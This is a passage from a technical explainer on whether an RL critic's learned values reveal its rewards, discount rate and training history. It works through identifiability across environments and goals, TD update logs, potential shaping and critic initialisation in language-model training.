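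If we have exact timelines for every room, we can sometimes work out the route. In the original three-room building, the hallway's timeline is 0, 0, 10; the storeroom's is 0, 10, 0; and the dock's is 10, 0, 0. One step after leaving the hallway, the robot's remaining timeline must be 0, 10, 0. Only the storeroom has that timeline, and no mixture of the other rooms' timelines matches it, so the robot must go there.

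This method stops working if several rooms have the same timeline or if a mixture of rooms can imitate another. For example, a room that gives 5 and ends the run has the same timeline as an even chance of reaching a dock worth 10 or breaking down. The method also needs a complete list of states and very accurate outputs, which a large neural-network critic is unlikely to provide.

We can't tell which channels the reward came from, even when we know both the timeline and the route, because the outputs for all the discount rates learn from the same total reward.

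## Does comparing several environments or several goals help?

A second critic is useful only if it shares something with the first. If engineers train critics in two buildings with the same rewards, the second critic helps them find the rewards because it adds a new value for every room but no new unknown rewards. If they instead train critics for several goals in one building, each goal adds an unknown reward function, but the layout stays the same, so the extra critics help them find the layout.

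### The same rewards in two buildings

Assume that rewards depend only on the state, that both critics use the same discount rate, and that we know how the robot moves in each building. If V and V' are the two critics' values, the Bellman equations are V = r + γP_πV and V' = r + γP'_πV'. Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards:

V − V' = γ(P_πV − P'_πV').

Only γ is unknown here. In the original building, the robot goes from the hallway (A) to the storeroom (B) to the dock (C), and the values are 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the engineers reroute it straight from the hallway to the dock and train a new critic, which gives the hallway a value of 9. For the hallway, the equation is

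8.1 − 9 = γ(9 − 10),

so γ is 0.9. The rewards then follow from r = V − γP_πV and are 0, 0 and 10. One extra number has ruled out all the other discount rates, and with them the explanations in which the hallway is an end in itself.

The result depends heavily on that extra number. The table shows what we would infer from four different hallway values in the second critic.

| Hallway value in second critic | How it could arise | Inferred γ | Inferred rewards in A, B, C |
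|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The assumptions hold | 0.9 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 9.09 | The critic is 1 per cent too high | 0.99 | −0.81, −0.9, 10 |
| 8.6 | The direct route has a penalty of 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.6, 4, 10 |
| 8.1 | Nobody retrained the critic | 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

In the third row, the reward depends on the action as well as the room, which breaks the first assumption. The engineers could not detect the mistake from the two sets of values, because rewards of 3.6, 4 and 10 with γ = 0.5 fit both critics exactly. If they had changed the robot's route in several rooms, they could have estimated γ separately for each room, and a disagreement between the estimates would have shown that something was wrong.

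The estimate of γ is less sensitive to error when the average value of the next state changes more. Rerouting the robot to the dock changes that average by only 1, so an error of 0.09 in the critic shifts the estimate by 0.09. If the engineers instead ended every run at the hallway, the hallway's value would fall from 8.1 to 0 and the average next value from 9 to 0. The same error would then shift the estimate by only 0.01.

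Some changes give no information. Suppose the new route is the shortcut that reaches the dock nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a breakdown. The average next value is still 9, so both sides of the equation are zero and every discount rate fits. This happens whenever the change doesn't alter the average next value in any state.

We also need to know exactly what changed. If we know only that the engineers altered what happens after the hallway, any discount rate from 0.09 up to 1 fits the two critics. At γ = 0.09, for example, the hallway itself might give a reward of 8.1, and the run might originally have ended there. The new route to the dock would then add 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, bringing the value to 9 again.

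Changing the policy can also help. When the robot uses the storeroom's two doors equally, its critic learns the same values whether the doors' rewards are 5 and −5 or 0 and 0. If the robot switches to using the left door three-quarters of the time, a newly trained critic gives the storeroom a value of 11.5 instead of 9. If γ is known to be 0.9, these values imply that the average reward over the doors rose from 0 to 2.5. The two averages give two equations, and the only rewards that satisfy both are 5 and −5. For a state with m actions, recovering the rewards this way takes m policies whose action probabilities in that state give independent equations.

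### The critic has to learn about the change

A trained critic is a fixed function of the state's description. If the engineers reroute the robot but the hallway looks the same, the critic still gives the hallway 8.1. Someone who mistakes that number for the hallway's value in the new building will infer the last row of the table, with a discount rate of zero and a reward in every room. The critic's unchanged output would look like evidence that the robot values the hallway for its own sake.

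Partial retraining causes a milder version of this error. With a step size of ½ and the dock's estimate already at 10, the hallway's estimate rises to 8.55 after one visit, which implies γ = 0.45. After five visits, the implied γ is 0.87. It approaches 0.9 only as the critic finishes learning.

Experiments on animals use a similar change for a different purpose, to separate habits from goal-directed actions. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* reports an early version of the lever-press test described in the first section, in which Adams and Dickinson used illness to put rats off their sucrose pellets. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, describes how researchers have used such tests this way since the 1980s. They call an action a habit if the animal keeps performing it after the outcome has lost its appeal.

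This comparison needs a lot of experimental control. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats could perform one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. The experimenters let them eat one food freely for an hour, then offered both actions for ten minutes without giving any food, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew about which action led to which food. The experimenters then offered both foods to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had eaten freely.

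A general loss of hunger could also reduce pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this by testing each mouse once after it has drunk the flavour it earned in training and once after it has drunk another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after the earned flavour. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 people likewise chose a picture less often once the outcome it predicted had lost its value. As a group, they also showed signs of planning ahead in a separate task.

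A frozen critic would fail every test of this kind, whatever rewards produced it, so the test is informative about the source of the critic's values only if the critic is retrained. Suppose the dock's reward of 10 is 7 for recharging and 3 for delivering a parcel. If the engineers switch off the delivery reward, keep the policy fixed and retrain the critic, the storeroom's value falls from 9 to 6.3. The difference of 2.7 is the delivery reward's share, which cannot be worked out from the original total.

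Such an experiment requires control over the reward, and someone with that control can often read the reward directly. The experiment also shows only what a new critic learns from the current rewards. The result applies to the old critic only if we assume that the engineers have not changed the rewards since the old critic was trained.

### Watching one agent in several environments

Observers who see only behaviour can use the same idea. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments an agent acts in. They assume the agent acts optimally in each environment, so the agent too must learn about every change.

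Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes optimal behaviour in any environment. They treat this as a choice of units and rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1. The second comes from having run too few experiments, and they show how to remove it.

If the observer can design any environment, the method has two stages. In the first, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in its pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two gives the larger reward. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

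In the second stage, the agent can stay in a state forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent switches. If it switches when the chance of the best state is 30 per cent, the original state's rescaled reward is 0.3. A single experiment can include a separate gamble for every state. With 1,000 states, about 30 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.001 of the full range.

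Comparing several environments would separate some of our explanations for the robot's values. Suppose the robot can stay in the storeroom forever or take a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of the dock and a 95 per cent chance of the hallway. If the rewards for the hallway, storeroom and dock are 0, 0 and 10, the gamble is worth 0.5 per step and staying is worth nothing, so the robot takes the gamble. If they are 3.6, 4 and 10, the gamble is worth 3.92 and staying is worth 4, so the robot stays.

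Real experimenters can rarely rearrange an environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also study an observer who can only build walls in a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may also give a smaller reward, but the observer cannot tell from the first maze. By adding walls, the observer learns that the agent also values y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

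Their algorithm picks each new maze by how many of the remaining candidate rewards it is guaranteed to exclude. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. Even with the best single maze and settings they found, the largest error in the inferred rewards was above 5. Repeated experiments reduced this error. But optimal behaviour can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere, whereas a single critic with unequal values can.

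### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that earn a bonus for unpredictability. As an earlier section showed, behaviour and values together determine the rewards of such an agent. If two agents have the same rewards but different environments or discount rates, their two formulas for the reward must agree for every action in every state:

λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] = λ log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s')].

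The marked symbols on the right belong to the second agent. We know both policies, both environments and both discount rates, so the only unknowns are the values V and Ṽ. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns. But extra equations help only if they are independent, so we need a condition on the two environments.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

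w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

can hold for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is the same in every state. Their Theorem 2 states that behaviour in such a pair determines the reward up to one constant added everywhere. If a non-constant solution existed, we could add w to one agent's values and w̃ to the other's without breaking any of the equations, and the inferred reward would change.

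Behaviour does not determine the remaining constant, but one accurate value from either agent's critic does, because adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. We first have to correct for the bonuses that an ordinary critic leaves out.

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a are placed side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. The results for all actions are then stacked. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states and rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The rank is one less than the full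 2n because the constant remains unknown.

In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move did not go as intended.

Two discount rates in a single environment can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if, for every quantity that varies between states, there is at least one state where its expected next value depends on the action. The delivery robot's building fails this test. It has four states, counting the end of the run, so the test requires three independent differences between actions. The robot has a choice only in the hallway, which supplies one.

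Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state, behaviour never fully identifies the reward, however many agents or environments we observe. For example, the robot might receive a bonus on sunny days, but it cannot change the weather, so the bonus has no effect on what it does, whichever building it is in.

A critic does not have this limitation. Suppose a robot stays in one room and receives 1 on sunny steps and 0 on rainy ones, and each step is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. At γ = 0.9, the room's value is 5.5 when it is sunny and 4.5 when it is rainy. The average next value is 5, which is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Subtracting this from the two values gives the correct rewards of 1 and 0.

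Restricting the possible rewards can also remove this ambiguity. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment, productivity changed independently of the firm's decisions, so the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment, behaviour in two environments determined the weights exactly. This result depends on choosing the right three quantities in advance.

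An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward. In a 400-state grid with changing wind, the reward was never identifiable, but after four agents had acted under different wind patterns, observing more agents added no information. Any reward that fitted the behaviour of all four then gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works whenever observing an agent in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

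All these tests need accurate transition probabilities. Small errors in estimated probabilities can make dependent equations look independent, so a rank calculated from data may be too high. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that accounts for these errors. Cao and colleagues add that even when the reward is identifiable, nearly dependent equations can turn small errors in the policies into large errors in the inferred reward.

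### Many goals in one environment

Some agents learn to pursue many goals, with a separate set of action values for each. Letcher and colleagues show that these values can reveal the dynamics if we already know the rewards. They count a reward when the agent arrives in a state, so the worth of arriving in s' under goal g is

M(s',g) = r_g(s') + γV_g(s').

The action value is the average of this worth over the places where the action might lead. If M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, then

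MP(s,a) = Q(s,a).

Here P(s,a) is the unknown list of next-state probabilities, and Q(s,a) lists the action's value under each goal. This M is not the matrix of expected visits from an earlier section.

Suppose the goal is to reach the dock, for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.9, arriving at the storeroom is worth 9, arriving at the dock is worth 10, and a breakdown is worth 0. If an action in the hallway has a value of 9, we can't tell from this goal alone whether it always leads to the storeroom or is the shortcut, which reaches the dock nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a breakdown.

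We can add a second goal that gives a reward of 1 for arriving at the storeroom and nothing anywhere else. If the action's value under this goal is 1, it leads to the storeroom, and if the value is 0, it never goes there, so it must be the shortcut. The action's values under the two goals, plus the fact that probabilities add up to 1, determine the chances of all three outcomes.

For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use a procedure called P-learning. It starts from a guess P₀ and repeatedly applies the update

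P_{k+1} = P_k − αM'(MP_k − Q),

where M' is the transpose of M and α is a small step size. The bracket is the difference between the action values that the current guess implies and the agent's actual ones. Q-learning, a common method for training agents, adjusts the values to fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts the model of the environment.

If the goals do not provide enough independent equations, the result of P-learning depends on the starting guess. With only the dock goal, P-learning that starts from either the storeroom or the shortcut explanation stays with that explanation. If it starts with equal chances of the storeroom, the dock and a breakdown, it settles on 0.47, 0.48 and 0.33, which are not valid probabilities because they add up to 1.28. Letcher and colleagues give a version that keeps the probabilities valid, but it cannot supply the missing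 information.

### How many goals does it take?

The number of goals needed depends on how unpredictable the environment is. If each action always has the same outcome, one goal is usually enough. We can tell where an action leads by finding the state whose value matches the action's value, so an action with a value of 9 leads to the storeroom and one with a value of 10 leads to the dock. This fails when two states have the same value, as when two squares in a maze are equally far from the goal. Adding a little random noise to the rewards during training almost always removes these ties.

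This matching also still works if every action value is off by less than Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest difference in worth between two states and m is the number of actions in each state. On the robot's usual route, arriving in the hallway, the storeroom and the dock is worth 8.1, 9 and 10 respectively, so Δ is 0.9. With two actions per state, the limit is about 0.16.

If an action can lead to any state with any probability, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. But if each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 goals almost always suffice when we know which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 when we don't.

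Extra discount rates or policies cannot generally replace extra goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms where the robot stays forever, with rewards of 0, 5 and 10 per step. At every discount rate, going to the middle room for certain has the same value as an even chance of the other two, so the values cannot distinguish these two possibilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that such cases exist in environments with four or more states, whatever single reward function the agent has, even if we know its action values for every policy and every discount rate.

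They tested the method in FourRooms, a maze with 68 open squares and three versions of the dynamics. They recovered each version's dynamics, then used them to plan routes for two tasks the agent had not trained on.

| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Goes one square in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise sideways | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
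| Teleporting | As in the first version, but four squares lead to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the first version, the researchers added noise to the rewards. In the second, they built into the method the constraint that a move could end only on the same square or one of its four neighbours. The third result is better than the theory guarantees, since an unrestricted environment with 68 states needs 68 goals.

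Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is harder because its angles and speeds vary continuously. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions. The action values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. This may be because the method uses the relations between neighbouring values, which can be right even when their overall level is wrong. Policies trained only in the recovered model were nearly optimal on three new tasks, including one that required a particular speed.

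Using many goals can single out one model of the environment even when that model is wrong. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with at least as many goals as states, almost any table of action values has a single best-fitting model, including a table from an agent that has barely trained. Two agents can also agree on a wrong model. In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on target positions and another on target speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors.

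### Each unknown needs the other

P-learning needs the rewards to calculate M, but when we are looking for the source of a critic's values, the rewards are what we want to find, and we need the dynamics to calculate them. If we know neither the rewards nor the dynamics, adding goals may not help, because each new goal adds one unknown reward for every new action value. Whatever dynamics we assume, we can still calculate rewards that fit each goal's action values exactly, as we could with a single critic.

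One way to break this circle is to use goals whose rewards we already know. Suppose an agent trained on many goals with rewards its designers wrote down, and on one with unknown rewards. We can recover the dynamics from the known goals, then use those dynamics to calculate the unknown rewards. In the robot's case, we can infer from the dock and storeroom goals that an action leads from the hallway to the storeroom. If a third critic for the same route gives the rooms values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and we know its discount rate is 0.9, the hallway's reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. A small error in the dynamics has a limited effect on the calculated reward. If the recovered model wrongly included a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown on the way, the result would be 0.08 instead of 0.

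We also don't need the whole map to work out one room's reward. The hallway's reward depends only on the discount rate, the hallway's value and the values of the rooms directly after it. An observer who has seen the robot leave the hallway many times can calculate that reward without knowing where the robot goes after the next room.

Knowing the result of a single action can be enough to recover a room's reward, even if we don't know where any other action leads. Suppose the robot can wait, which leaves it in the same room for one step, and that rewards depend only on the room. The action value of waiting is then r(s) + γV(s). For the hallway, this is 7.29, and subtracting 0.9 × 8.1 gives a reward of 0.

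With two goals, waiting can reveal the discount rate as well. Suppose we know that the hallway gives the same reward under both goals, but not what that reward is. Under the original goal, the hallway has a value of 8.1 and waiting has a value of 7.29. Under a goal that gives a reward of 1 in the storeroom and nothing elsewhere, these values are 0.9 and 0.81. Subtracting removes the hallway's reward:

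7.29 − 0.81 = γ(8.1 − 0.9),

so γ is 0.9. This calculation requires a critic with action values, because state values alone do not include the value of waiting. It also requires training data in which the robot sometimes waited, since a network's estimate for an action it has never seen may be badly wrong.

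## Does the training record settle it?

A critic receives rewards during training, so a training record can reveal much about those rewards that the finished values do not. How much depends on what the engineers saved. In the table, every record except the last also lists the transitions, the step size α and the discount rate γ.

| Record | What it gives an observer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
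| Every reward | The rewards themselves | Rewards for moves the agent never made, and reward channels if the log has only totals |
| Copies of the critic before and after each update | The same rewards, by calculation | The same, and rounding errors can matter |
| Only the changes in the estimates | The rewards, up to potential shaping | Whether a value began as a reward or as a starting estimate |
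| Only the final weights | The values | Everything in the earlier sections |

A full log can also show which training events produced a value. When values are stored in a table, each update takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the target, so every value is a weighted sum of past rewards and starting estimates.

In the first section's example, where the step size was ½ and all estimates started at zero, the storeroom's estimate was 4.5 after three runs. Of that, 2.25 came from the dock's reward on the first run and 2.25 from its reward on the second. The third run's reward had not reached the storeroom yet. If the dock's estimate had started at 10, the storeroom's would have been 7.875, and the extra 3.375 would have come from that starting estimate rather than from any reward.

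In a neural network, the contributions of individual rewards can't simply be added up, because the effect of an update depends on all the weights at that moment. An engineer who has the starting weights and the order of the updates can instead replay the log with one reward set to zero and see how the final critic changes.

### Solving one update for the reward

The TD rule changes the estimate for state s by α(R + γV(s') − V(s)). If we know the estimates before and after the update, only R is unknown:

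R = (V_new(s) − V_old(s))/α + V_old(s) − γV_old(s').

On the robot's second run, the storeroom's estimate rose from 0 to 2.25 while the dock's was 5. The storeroom's reward was therefore 2.25/0.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The dock's estimate then rose from 5 to 7.5, and the run ended there, so the dock's reward was 2.5/0.5 + 5 = 10.

Both answers are correct, although the critic was still far from the true values. If we had treated its estimates after that run as exact and inverted the Bellman equation, we would have got −4.5 for the storeroom and 7.5 for the dock.

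We do need the right step size. If we thought α was ¼, we would calculate a reward of 4.5 in the storeroom and 15 at the dock. Repeated updates can expose the mistake. The dock's estimate rose by 2.5 on the second run and by 1.25 on the third, and only α = ½ and a reward of 10 fit both changes.

Small step sizes magnify rounding errors. If the saved estimates have two decimal places and α is 0.01, the calculated reward can be off by about 1. Copies saved far apart can also leave the number of visits between them unclear. Suppose one copy gives the dock 0 and the next gives it 8.75. With α = ½, the change could come from three visits with a reward of 10 each or one visit with a reward of 17.5.

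In a neural network, a TD update changes each weight by α times the TD error times the rate at which V(s) changes with that weight. An observer can therefore calculate the error, and then the reward, from the change in any weight whose rate is nonzero. But programs usually combine many transitions in one update, and each transition has its own unknown error. The observer can recover every error from the weight changes only if no transition's list of rates is a linear combination of the others'. Many programs also carry over part of earlier updates, so the observer needs that saved state too.

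### Why starting values fade

To see what happens to the starting values, imagine two table critics that learn from exactly the same experience but start with different estimates. Let d(s) be the gap between them at state s. After an update, the gap is

(1 − α)d(s) + αγd(s').

The reward cancels because both critics received it. If M is the largest gap at any state, the updated state's new gap is at most (1 − α(1 − γ))M. Once every state has had an update, the largest gap has shrunk by at least that factor, and it keeps shrinking with each further round.

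With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the largest gap falls by at least 5 per cent per round. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed fall is only 0.1 per cent per round, so halving the gap could take up to about 700 rounds.

Masset and colleagues note that TD converges to the true values under very general conditions. A robot that began with wildly optimistic estimates and one that began at zero both end with 8.1, 9 and 10. We can't tell from those values which robot is which, or in what order either one found the rooms.

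The estimates lose this history only if the robot visits every state often enough. Suppose the building also has a cellar that gives no reward and ends the run, and the cellar's estimate starts at 20. If the robot enters it only once in training, with α = ½, the estimate falls to 10, which makes the cellar look as valuable as the dock. A room the robot never enters keeps its starting value, and TD can pass that value on to rooms that lead there.

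An agent's starting action values can affect its performance for a long time, even in simple tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using shaping rewards based on the true optimal value of each state, which is about the best guidance a function of states can offer. When all action values started at zero, the agent soon learned to reach the goal. When they started at 1 or −1, its performance had not converged after 100,000 steps.

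### When a starting value imitates a reward

Potential shaping and starting values are closely related. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners with the same experience. One receives the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every move. The other receives no shaping, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s).

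Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical updates throughout training. Suppose their estimates have changed by the same amounts so far. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first learner's TD error. The second learner's error includes the same two terms because its estimates for s' and s are higher by Φ(s') and Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, so the next changes are equal.

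The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other TD methods. The table shows this result for the robot's state values, with α = ½, γ = 0.9 and a potential of 4 in the storeroom and 6 at the dock.

| | Shaped learner: storeroom, dock | Learner with a head start: storeroom, dock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |
| After one run | 0.7, 2 | 4.7, 8 |
| After two runs | 1.95, 3 | 5.95, 9 |
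| After many runs | 5, 4 | 9, 10 |

Every change is the same in both columns, but the values always differ by exactly 4 and 6.

The learners also behave identically if their action rule depends only on the differences between action values in the same state, because adding Φ(s) to every action's value there doesn't change those differences. Most common rules work this way, including always taking the best action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and choosing with probabilities that rise exponentially with value. A rule that uses absolute values can make the learners behave differently. For example, a robot that shuts down whenever its best action value is below 3 might shut down under shaping but not with the head start.

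The updates alone don't determine the reward, because they depend on the starting estimate too. Suppose a log shows only that the dock's estimate rose by 2 and then by 1. With α = ½, the reward must exceed the starting estimate by 4. The reward could be 4 with a starting estimate of 0, or 10 with a starting estimate of 6. If the log also included the starting estimate, we could calculate the reward.

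A single copy of the critic from any known moment is just as good, because we can use the logged changes to work out its estimates at every other moment. If the dock's estimate was 9 after two runs, it must have started at 6.

Even a penalty on every step can have the same effect on learning as higher starting values. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step produces the same updates as raising every starting value by 10.

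The equivalence is exact only if the run never ends, because the potential has to be zero at the end. In the robot's building, the difference would show up at the dock, where the first update has an error of 9 with the penalty and a starting value of zero, but an error of 0 with the higher starting value. Müller and Kudenko also cite a result that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

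Shaping can bring in values from an older training history. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, study potentials derived from records of other agents' behaviour. In their example, a walking robot's true best value is 5.5 when stable and 5 when unstable. Values estimated from an incompetent walker's record are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, because the walker reacted to something missing from the record. A potential based on those estimates would penalise a new robot for becoming stable. The new robot's log would contain the penalty but not the old record it came from.

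### A high value may only mean more practice

If training stops early, a state's value depends on how often the critic updated it as well as on the rewards. For example, a critic might start at zero and move halfway toward the discounted total after each run. A state one step from a reward of 10 then has a value of 4.5 after one visit. A state five steps from the same reward has a value of 4.4 after two visits, so the two states look almost equally close to the reward.

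Masset and colleagues show that several discount rates can remove this ambiguity. If every output starts at zero and uses the same step size, too little practice shrinks all the outputs by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. In the example, the ratio of the value at γ = 0.9 to the value at γ = 0.5 is 1.8 for the near state and about 19 for the far one. Masset and colleagues' test on a simulated track used three discount rates and worked even before the values had converged.

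The outputs must start from similar estimates and learn in similar ways. If the near state's output at γ = 0.5 had started at 1, the ratio after one visit would be 1.5, and we would estimate that the reward is about 0.7 steps away.

### Critics that start as reward models

In language-model training, a critic can estimate values before it has learned from any reward in its new task. A language model writes a response in small pieces of text called tokens. A reward model, usually trained on people's preferences, scores the whole response. The critic predicts that score from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The reward model and the critic both output one number for a piece of text, so engineers have often used a copy of the reward model as the starting critic.

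Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that initializing the critic from the reward model can ruin training on problems that need long reasoning. The reward model has learned to score only complete responses, so it tends to score an unfinished response lower the more text is missing. A critic should instead predict how the response will turn out, so a good response can have a high value from its first token.

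A copied reward model's estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer, and each rise produces a positive TD error. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.1 per token and there is no reward yet. To calculate a token's credit, the training method adds up the TD errors that follow it, multiplying each by 0.95 for every token of delay. A token followed by 20 such rises gets credit of about 1.3, while one followed by only two gets about 0.2. None of this credit comes from a reward. Yuan and colleagues trace a collapse in response length to this bias toward early tokens.

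The same factor of 0.95 makes the bias disappear slowly. If the critic learns from targets built this way, the final reward makes up 0.6 per cent of the target for a token 100 places before the end. The rest comes from the critic's own estimates for later tokens.

Their remedy is to train the critic before the actor starts to change, using responses from a fixed policy and the actual final rewards. The standard method solved 5.6 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4 per cent, and also using the full final reward in the critic's later targets raised it to 41.9 per cent. *VAPO* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and adopts the same pretraining.

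*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models differ systematically in the values they favour, depending on the language model they started from. A critic copied from a reward model could inherit those differences, so its relevant training history may extend back to the language model's pretraining. The study did not test critics.

Many current methods for training language models on reasoning don't use a critic. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps one but gives it a new output layer with very small starting weights. It then pretrains the critic on responses from several policies of different strengths, because the initial policy produces too few long, correct answers.

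The critic's pretraining data also affect its values. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the data contain equal numbers of responses from a policy that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and one that solves it 80 per cent of the time. Before the first token, nothing in the critic's input shows which policy will answer, so it learns a value of 0, although the correct values are −0.6 and 0.6. Shen and colleagues keep updating the critic on the actor's own responses, which should correct this. But a record that begins with the actor's training would omit the pretraining that set the critic's initial values.

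### Watching an agent learn

An observer without access to the critic may still see the agent's behaviour improve. Each improvement is evidence about the rewards, much as each update to the critic is.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent earns a bonus for unpredictability, with weight λ, and improves in a particular way. It evaluates its current policy π₁ and then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which gives a new policy π₂. Taking logarithms gives

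Q(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + c(s),

where c(s) is unknown. Putting this into the Bellman equation for π₁ gives

R(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγE[D(s')] + c(s) − γE[c(s')].

Here D(s') measures how far π₂ has moved from π₁ in the next state, and the observer can calculate it from the two policies. The last two terms are potential shaping, with Φ = −c. Two successive policies therefore determine the reward up to shaping, if the observer also knows γ, λ and the dynamics. If the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, Jacq and colleagues can recover the reward up to a constant.

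In a small grid world, an observer was given a random policy, which scored −19.7, and its first improvement, which scored 0.72. The observer inferred a reward from these two policies, trained on it and scored 5.68, the highest possible. When the observer had only sampled behaviour instead of exact policies, its results depended on how the learner improved. It beat some learners but scored 3.65 against 3.99 for one that used Q-learning.

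Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, solve the agent's update more directly. They assume that it adjusts its policy's parameters θ in the direction that most increases its expected reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each update is then

θ_new − θ_old = αGw,

where w lists the unknown weights and G shows how each parameter affects the expected total of each feature. If the observer knows α and G and no feature is redundant, one update determines w. Averaging over several updates helps when the estimate of G is noisy.

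This method avoids the shaping ambiguity only because of the features chosen. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it has no effect on the update. If some mixture of the features amounted to shaping, the equation would no longer have a unique solution. If the step size is also unknown, doubling it and halving every reward leaves the update the same.

Ramponi and colleagues also handle the case where the observer sees only behaviour and must estimate the policies and step sizes. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. They assume a known, small step size, which lets them treat a few successive runs as coming from one policy.

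An observer can learn about the rewards from a learner's mistakes, but a good learner soon stops making them. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler with several slot machines. They prove that the more the agent explores, the more accurately an observer can estimate the rewards.

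The number of times an efficient learner tries a poor option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The best achievable error in estimating that option's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the error takes four times as many tries. Getting that many tries means raising the number of rounds to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

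*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner's action rule also matters. If we know only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice eventually vanishes, we can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. If the learner chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with that action's estimated reward, and its estimates approach the true rewards, we can work out those sizes from how often it takes each action, provided we know how steeply the probabilities rise and what the rewards add up to.

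While the agent is still learning, its actions reflect its current estimates, which may be wrong. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the estimates instead of the true rewards. They show that this works while the learner still explores, but becomes unstable once the learner nearly always picks one option, because very different estimates then produce almost the same behaviour. After the robot's first run, its estimate for the dock was 5. An observer who perfectly decoded its choices at that moment would recover 5, although the dock had just given a reward of 10.

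## Can the critic's internal structure reveal the source?

Engineers can build a critic so that its parts show which rewards its values come from. Otherwise, an observer can search its hidden layers for traces of the rewards, but training may not have left any.

### One output per reward channel

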